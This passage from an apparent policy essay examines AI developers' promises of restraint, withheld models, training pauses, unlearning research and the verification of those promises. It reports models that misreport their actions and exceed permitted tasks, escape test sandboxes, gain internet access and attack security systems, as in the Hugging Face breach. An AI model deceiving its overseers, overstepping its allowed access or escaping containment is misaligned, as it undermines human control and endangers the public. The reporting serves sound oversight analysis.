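| Releasing it with model safeguards | The weights, and usually versions from before refusal training | Switching off filters, or going back to an earlier version | Minutes to days |
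| Limiting access to selected users | The weights and a working version with fewer restrictions | Letting more users in | Minutes |
| Removing the capability | The data and methods, and the original weights unless the company deletes them | Going back to the original, or retraining | Minutes with the original, days to months without |

Much of the delay before a release comes from a careful company's checks, which a company that no longer cared about its promise could skip. Developers usually build up a model's abilities before training it to refuse requests, so earlier versions without refusals exist, and storing them costs very little.

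### The same model with different access

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has safeguards designed to allow work in those fields, and only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use it, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

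Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Fable 5 passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model too weak to complete them (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic described this safeguard as a configuration applied while the model runs, separate from the weights. If the later pair works the same way, Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing a setting, which customers can't do because they receive only the model's answers, not its weights.

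OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has more of the restraint trained into the model. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy. The rating means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive work. Other users get a model trained to refuse requests for those functions, with filters around it. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

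OpenAI would have to retrain Astra or go back to an earlier version to remove a trained refusal, whereas it could simply switch off a filter. But OpenAI was already using a less restricted configuration before the launch, since it measured Astra's cyber abilities with Daybreak Blue access and noted that the results did not describe the default product. It also planned from the start to widen access, so the limit was partly a matter of timing.

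### Models that stay inside the company

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. A company that cancels a release can still keep the weights and train the model further, use it internally or build a later product from it.

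Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wanted development to be safe internally too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". Her statement implies that a model can fail the test for release and still be acceptable for OpenAI's own staff to use.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took the stronger step of deactivating an unnamed model that had played a key part in the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Deactivation could mean that OpenAI has barred anyone from running the model, or that it has deleted the weights. Only deletion would leave the company without the model, and even then it would have the data and methods to train another.

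Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, described a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. The companies already use the withheld models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and another at OpenAI helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

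Anthropic has put one limit on its own use of its models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that safety, security and alignment work are exempt and that Anthropic decides which projects count. The rule is still unusual, because most restrictions on a withheld model apply only to people outside the company.

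### Paused training

A large model first learns from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers stopped or postponed both kinds of training in 2026.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | What the developer wanted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
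| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after a model reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better protection of its weights and better alignment work |

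OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. The post, dated 18 August, called the largest run "planned", but two weeks later OpenAI said it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear how much of the training it had already done. If a run has begun, the saved weights preserve its progress, much as partly enriched uranium preserves the work that went into it.

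The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed both training and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

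The security work determined how long these pauses lasted. OpenAI still had its chips, data and staff, so it could decide to restart once it was satisfied with that work. It wrote that the summer's security work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Anthropic's postponement was less of a sacrifice in the short run, because postponing pretraining delays a future model but doesn't affect products already on sale. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

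### Whether a capability can be removed

Researchers have tried two main ways of removing a capability from a model, which seems like the most complete form of restraint. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, while filtering takes the relevant documents out of the data before training. Experiments suggest that most unlearning only hides the knowledge and that filtering comes closer to removing it.

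Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models trained to unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their earlier accuracy. If unlearning had erased the facts, retraining on some should not have brought back the rest.

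In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. It learned to behave like the ignorant model, but a little further training restored what it had known. Unlearning was much more durable when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the answers of a model that had already undergone unlearning. The new model learned the behaviour without most of the hidden capability. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, partly scrambling the old weights instead of starting afresh could match the durability of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing.

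*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the strongest evidence for filtering training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without documents related to biological threats, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models still resisted learning it after training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models given safeguards after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let the model search for it.

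The amount of retraining matters for judging how permanent this is. The models had originally trained on about 550 billion tokens:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05 percent

Even ten or twenty times as much retraining would be small compared with the original training run. A thief without the right data or expertise might give up, but the company that trained the model could probably put the knowledge back.

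Another method could let a developer release a model without knowledge of a chosen subject and keep the complete version. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues trained small models so that such knowledge collected in one part of the network, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after a standard unlearning method.

None of these experiments used a model close to Astra's size, and most dealt with factual knowledge. Cyber ability is probably harder to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. OpenAI's first warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together.

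Filtering also leaves the developer with the documents it removed, already separated from the rest. Filtering can protect the public from a released model, and it limits what a thief gains by stealing the filtered weights. It limits the developer much less, unless the company deletes its unfiltered version or never trains one.

### Why developers keep such models

Defence is the reason developers give most often. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, and limited early access gives those people a head start. OpenAI restricted Astra to businesses at first for this purpose, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). There is some evidence that this works. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a single evaluation, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. The Straits Times'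 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in tests after the September incident, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released corrected versions. The value of a head start depends on whether defenders install the repairs before attackers have a comparable model.

Developers also need unrestricted models for testing, and old models are useful for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its safety evaluations without filters to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI could not have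 made that comparison if it had deleted Sol. It later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He adds that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. This strategic argument is the closest to a hedging state's, because he treats a dangerous capability as insurance against a rival. The argument may be right, but it could justify keeping almost any model. But he also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

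Companies also keep models because the models make money and speed up research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considers research the more dangerous use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argues that a company that cannot trust its safeguards to prevent public misuse of a model has even less reason to let that model build its successor. An untrustworthy model could corrupt its successor's training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. He would forbid companies to use a model for that work until it had been public for at least 90 days. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a release takes effort that a company could spend on research.

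Patel's argument is strong for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because if it exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions, that would be at least as dangerous in OpenAI's own data centres as in a customer's office. The argument is weaker for Mythos, where much of the worry is about malicious customers. Anthropic knows its own researchers and can watch what they do, and they have no obvious reason to attack a power grid. Patel therefore overstates his case when he says that the problems of public release are a subset of those of internal use. Anthropic does accept part of his argument. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

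### Where the weapons comparison fails

The nuclear comparison works best for a model that a developer has not yet trained, and it fails in several ways for a finished model.

Model weights are harder to account for than plutonium because they are so easy to copy. A state that puts 8 kg of plutonium into a bomb has 8 kg less in store, and a theft leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and one copy is enough to make thousands more. No number of copies corresponds to a significant quantity, and deleting one doesn't show that no others exist. Chips are the nearest equivalent to a scarce material, since they limit how many copies can run at once. The ease of copying also explains why developers put so much effort into preventing theft. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra, and Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a reason for postponing its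 next training run.

Model weights also do not degrade the way weapons designers' skills do, so a developer does not have to keep anyone in practice to preserve a model's capability. A stored model will perform as well in ten years as it does today if somebody keeps hardware that can run it. It may still become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it could exploit.

Most of the promises limit use but, unlike the NPT, not possession. Anthropic has Mythos and promises to be careful about who uses it, which is closer to a nuclear-armed state's policy on when it would use its weapons. Breakout time is therefore a poor measure for a finished model, because it is always close to zero. It is more useful to know who inside the company can change the settings, how many people have to agree, and whether anyone outside would find out.

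Careful and careless developers both keep their models, so keeping one is not evidence of bad faith and should barely change an observer's opinion of a company's intentions. Unlike Iran's 60 percent uranium, the weights behind Mythos have an obvious civil use, because Fable's customers use the same weights every day.

A model can also do harm that nobody at the company chose. Plutonium in a guarded store stays there until a person moves it, and the danger in nuclear latency comes mainly from what a government may later decide. With Astra, OpenAI plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and says the risk of unauthorised actions exists during internal development as well as after release. In July, OpenAI's models, including one it had never released, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while attempting a cybersecurity evaluation.

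## How promises about AI have been worded and kept

AI developers made their first joint safety promises in July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted a list of voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test new models with outside experts before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies signed later. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company set its own level and judged its own compliance.

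The newest promises date from September 2026. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would allow embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with ongoing access to its models and staff. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and leaves the companies considerable control over what outsiders can see.

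| Promise | What the developer forswears or offers | Who can change it | Notice | What outsiders receive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Offers testing before release and protection of weights | Each company, by ceasing to comply | None | What the company publishes | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Forswears models whose risk it cannot keep below its own limit | Each company sets its own limit | None | A published framework | None |
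| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Forswears some development without a strong safety case, in certain competitive situations | The board | Publication by the day it takes effect | Redacted risk reports every three to six months, sometimes with outside review | None |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 text | Forswears deploying high-risk models without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI | None | System cards | None |
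| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 text | Forswears releasing models past set capability levels without a safety case | Google DeepMind | None | Model cards and test reports | None |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Offers employee-like access | Each company | None | Evaluators' reports, after redaction | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Offers internal controls and outside auditors | Each signatory | None reported | Depends on the auditor's terms | None |

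American regulators can sue a company that deceives its customers, and breaking a safety promise might count as deception. But they would have to prove that the promise was specific enough to mislead someone, and most AI safety promises are not that specific.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

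Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. If several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is perhaps the most likely case, the policy requires no delay, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" one.

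The company's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It moved some of the more demanding future ones, such as security against very capable state hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

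The employee who led the rewrite acknowledged in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it from the start. The critic is right about the impression. The old policy did have a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger level without them, but few people would have taken that for the main message. The footnote was also an exception to a general duty to stop, which the new policy does not contain.

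OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change. Google DeepMind's framework says that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do. All three companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no such exception. A company would break them if it went ahead with a model it considered intolerably risky, but it could avoid the breach by raising its own risk limit first.

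Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes wait without being obliged to. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said the company postponed its next pretraining run as a precaution, not in response to an incident, and the company moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. Its shares rose 8 percent. The company can end the delay, or extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging either decision.

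### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the changes.

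Members of the NPT have never amended its text. A state can leave at three months' notice, but it cannot reword its obligations and remain a member in good standing. By contrast, an AI developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements can change the requirement and stay in compliance throughout.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic said that the main danger from models covered by the standard came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may well be correct, but the timing made it hard to tell whether Anthropic made the change for those reasons or because it was convenient.

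Anthropic has also reported lapses in following its safety policy. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and did not design others to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses had created little risk. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

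Other revisions made the policy stricter. One in April 2026 gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers and to ask for a review. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report. But it also requires the company to share the fully unredacted version with only 200 or more staff, where previously everyone with regular clearance had to receive it. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for this change.

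Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. The policy describes these goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outside bounty hunters.

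### The threshold Anthropic met in November

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026. The July revision added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

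METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two studies of the question on 5 November. For the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports their estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

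On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus as saying that the decision rested on what the company expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about the trend.

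Anthropic deserves some credit for a decision that was embarrassing to announce during a share sale, but the consequences under its policy are modest. It must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such models, and must delay development only in the two competitive situations described above. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

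### Limits on military use

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name. The company then removed those words and kept a broader rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said the new wording was clearer and allowed national security work that fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency on securing software. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the old rule had plainly excluded military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril to defend against drones.

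In 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing military drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Two of its leaders, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch replied that Google's decision to abandon its own limits showed why voluntary principles could not replace law.

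Anthropic kept a limit of this kind under heavier pressure. Its terms with the US Department of Defense barred the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, arguing that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

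The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Critics said those limits mostly restated existing law.

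Two days before it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. One difference between the two commitments is that the military limits were terms agreed with a customer, who could not remove them without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy, which contained the promise to pause, without anyone else's agreement.

### How far the embedded evaluators have got

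Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, explained why outsiders want this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI then announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

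| Evaluator and developer | Team and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
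| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Tools for examining models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

The details of METR's position at Anthropic come from 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report.

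OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits as essential. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

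Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI had earlier fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

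Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. It reports that the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they did not fully trust. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is more balanced. He welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. That seems fair, since OpenAI measured itself against the weaker promise once it started reporting its progress.

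Anthropic's programme comes closer to its pledge but has problems. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because employee-level access gives them far more documents than they can read. Anthropic also pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

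### Scores for compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance with the eight commitments from 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments and applied it to what sixteen companies had disclosed. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

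The method measures disclosure better than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but discloses nothing about its security gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. The secure company may have a good reason not to disclose. The commitments are also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, uses a panel of experts to grade companies on safety more broadly. Anthropic got the best grade in its July 2025 index, a C+. The grades reflect what the panel thinks companies should do, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a low grade.

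Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing such information, so both sides could defend their reading.

### What states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had agreed on such a statement about AI. They did not define human control, exchange any information about their systems, or say how either would answer an accusation of cheating.

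Outsiders could check whether each country repeats the principle in its published doctrine and whether its officials say that a person gives the final order. They could hardly check the software that sorts the warnings and recommends a response. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have only formal control. The promise is still plausible, because neither leader has much reason to hand the decision to a computer.

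Dozens of states have endorsed a 2023 political declaration, led by the United States, on responsible military use of AI. It calls for senior officials to review high-consequence uses and for commanders to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, and China has not endorsed it.

The US government's arrangement with developers is even harder to assess. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to release the voluntary framework behind this review, which was still unpublished three months after the order.

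### Where law replaces promise

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The heaviest duties, on assessing and reducing severe risks, apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

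California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earns over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold.

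New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California law makes a company's promise enforceable but lets the company write it. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in documents separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, California can enforce only the weaker of the two documents.

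In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can compel a company to hand over documents, so the case could give outsiders evidence they have not obtained through any voluntary promise.

The companies are also trying to shape the law. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin fears that the federal rules replacing them would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied by pointing to Anthropic's support for California's law, its delay of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon. Changing the state rules this way would at least require a public vote in Congress.

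## Whether outsiders could verify an AI developer's promise

Embedded evaluators and new laws give outsiders some access to AI developers, but what that access can prove depends on what a developer has promised. A promise of restraint can contain up to four claims:

1. The developer has done no forbidden training.
2. It has kept no model with the forbidden capability.
3. Nobody inside the company uses a model in a way the promise rules out.
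4. The company could not resume the work quickly.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said only that customers would not get the model, which any customer can check.

Most research on verification is about treaties between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make cheating vastly more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A company is easier to check in some ways, because it mostly uses data centres that suppliers and local officials know about, and its employees can resign and talk. However, no treaty obliges it to admit inspectors.

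### What each method can observe

| Method | What it observes | Maturity | Intrusiveness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power accounting | How many chips a developer has and how hard they work | A chip registry could start within a year, but telling tasks apart by power use is unproven | Low to moderate | Unlisted chips, or permitted work as cover |
| Site inspection | Chips, cabling, and whether machines are on | Usable now | High | Inspectors see the hardware but not the computation |
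| Hardware-enabled guarantees | What a chip computes and which chips it works with | Needs years of development | Moderate, if the design protects secrets | Tampering, hidden flaws, older chips without the device |
| Model evaluation | What a model does on chosen tasks | Routine, but the science is young | Low through ordinary access, high with the weights | The wrong model, or tests that miss an ability |
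| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, tools and discussions | Pilots since October 2026 | High | Limits on access, too much material, redaction |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects, plans and purposes | Usable now | Moderate to high | Few people know, or they stay loyal or afraid |

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or stop it from joining a large cluster. A network tap is a simpler device that copies the data passing between chips.

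Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years start only once someone funds the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the devices had yet to be built or stress-tested. In April 2026 the designers of one network tap were still estimating the cost of a demonstration device, which they expected to be about the same as employing a small team of engineers for a few months (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, 2026). Lack of money is therefore unlikely to be what has prevented a prototype.

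Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three rely on hardware and three on people, including national intelligence agencies. They think a full version of any one could be enough by itself, but that a determined cheat could probably get around the hardware until researchers solve several hard problems. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

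Both sides also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, worry that a government could plant a subtle flaw at the design stage, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. One of their solutions is to have two rival blocs each supply a processor, with the chip locking if the two disagree. They also suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody has compromised 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

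1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Detection is nearly certain when 10,000 devices are compromised, provided the tests can recognise a bad device, but the chance falls to one in a thousand when only one is compromised. Sampling is therefore a good protection against secret training, which needs many chips, but not against the theft of model weights, for which Aarne and Petrie think one device may be enough.

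### Whether forbidden training took place

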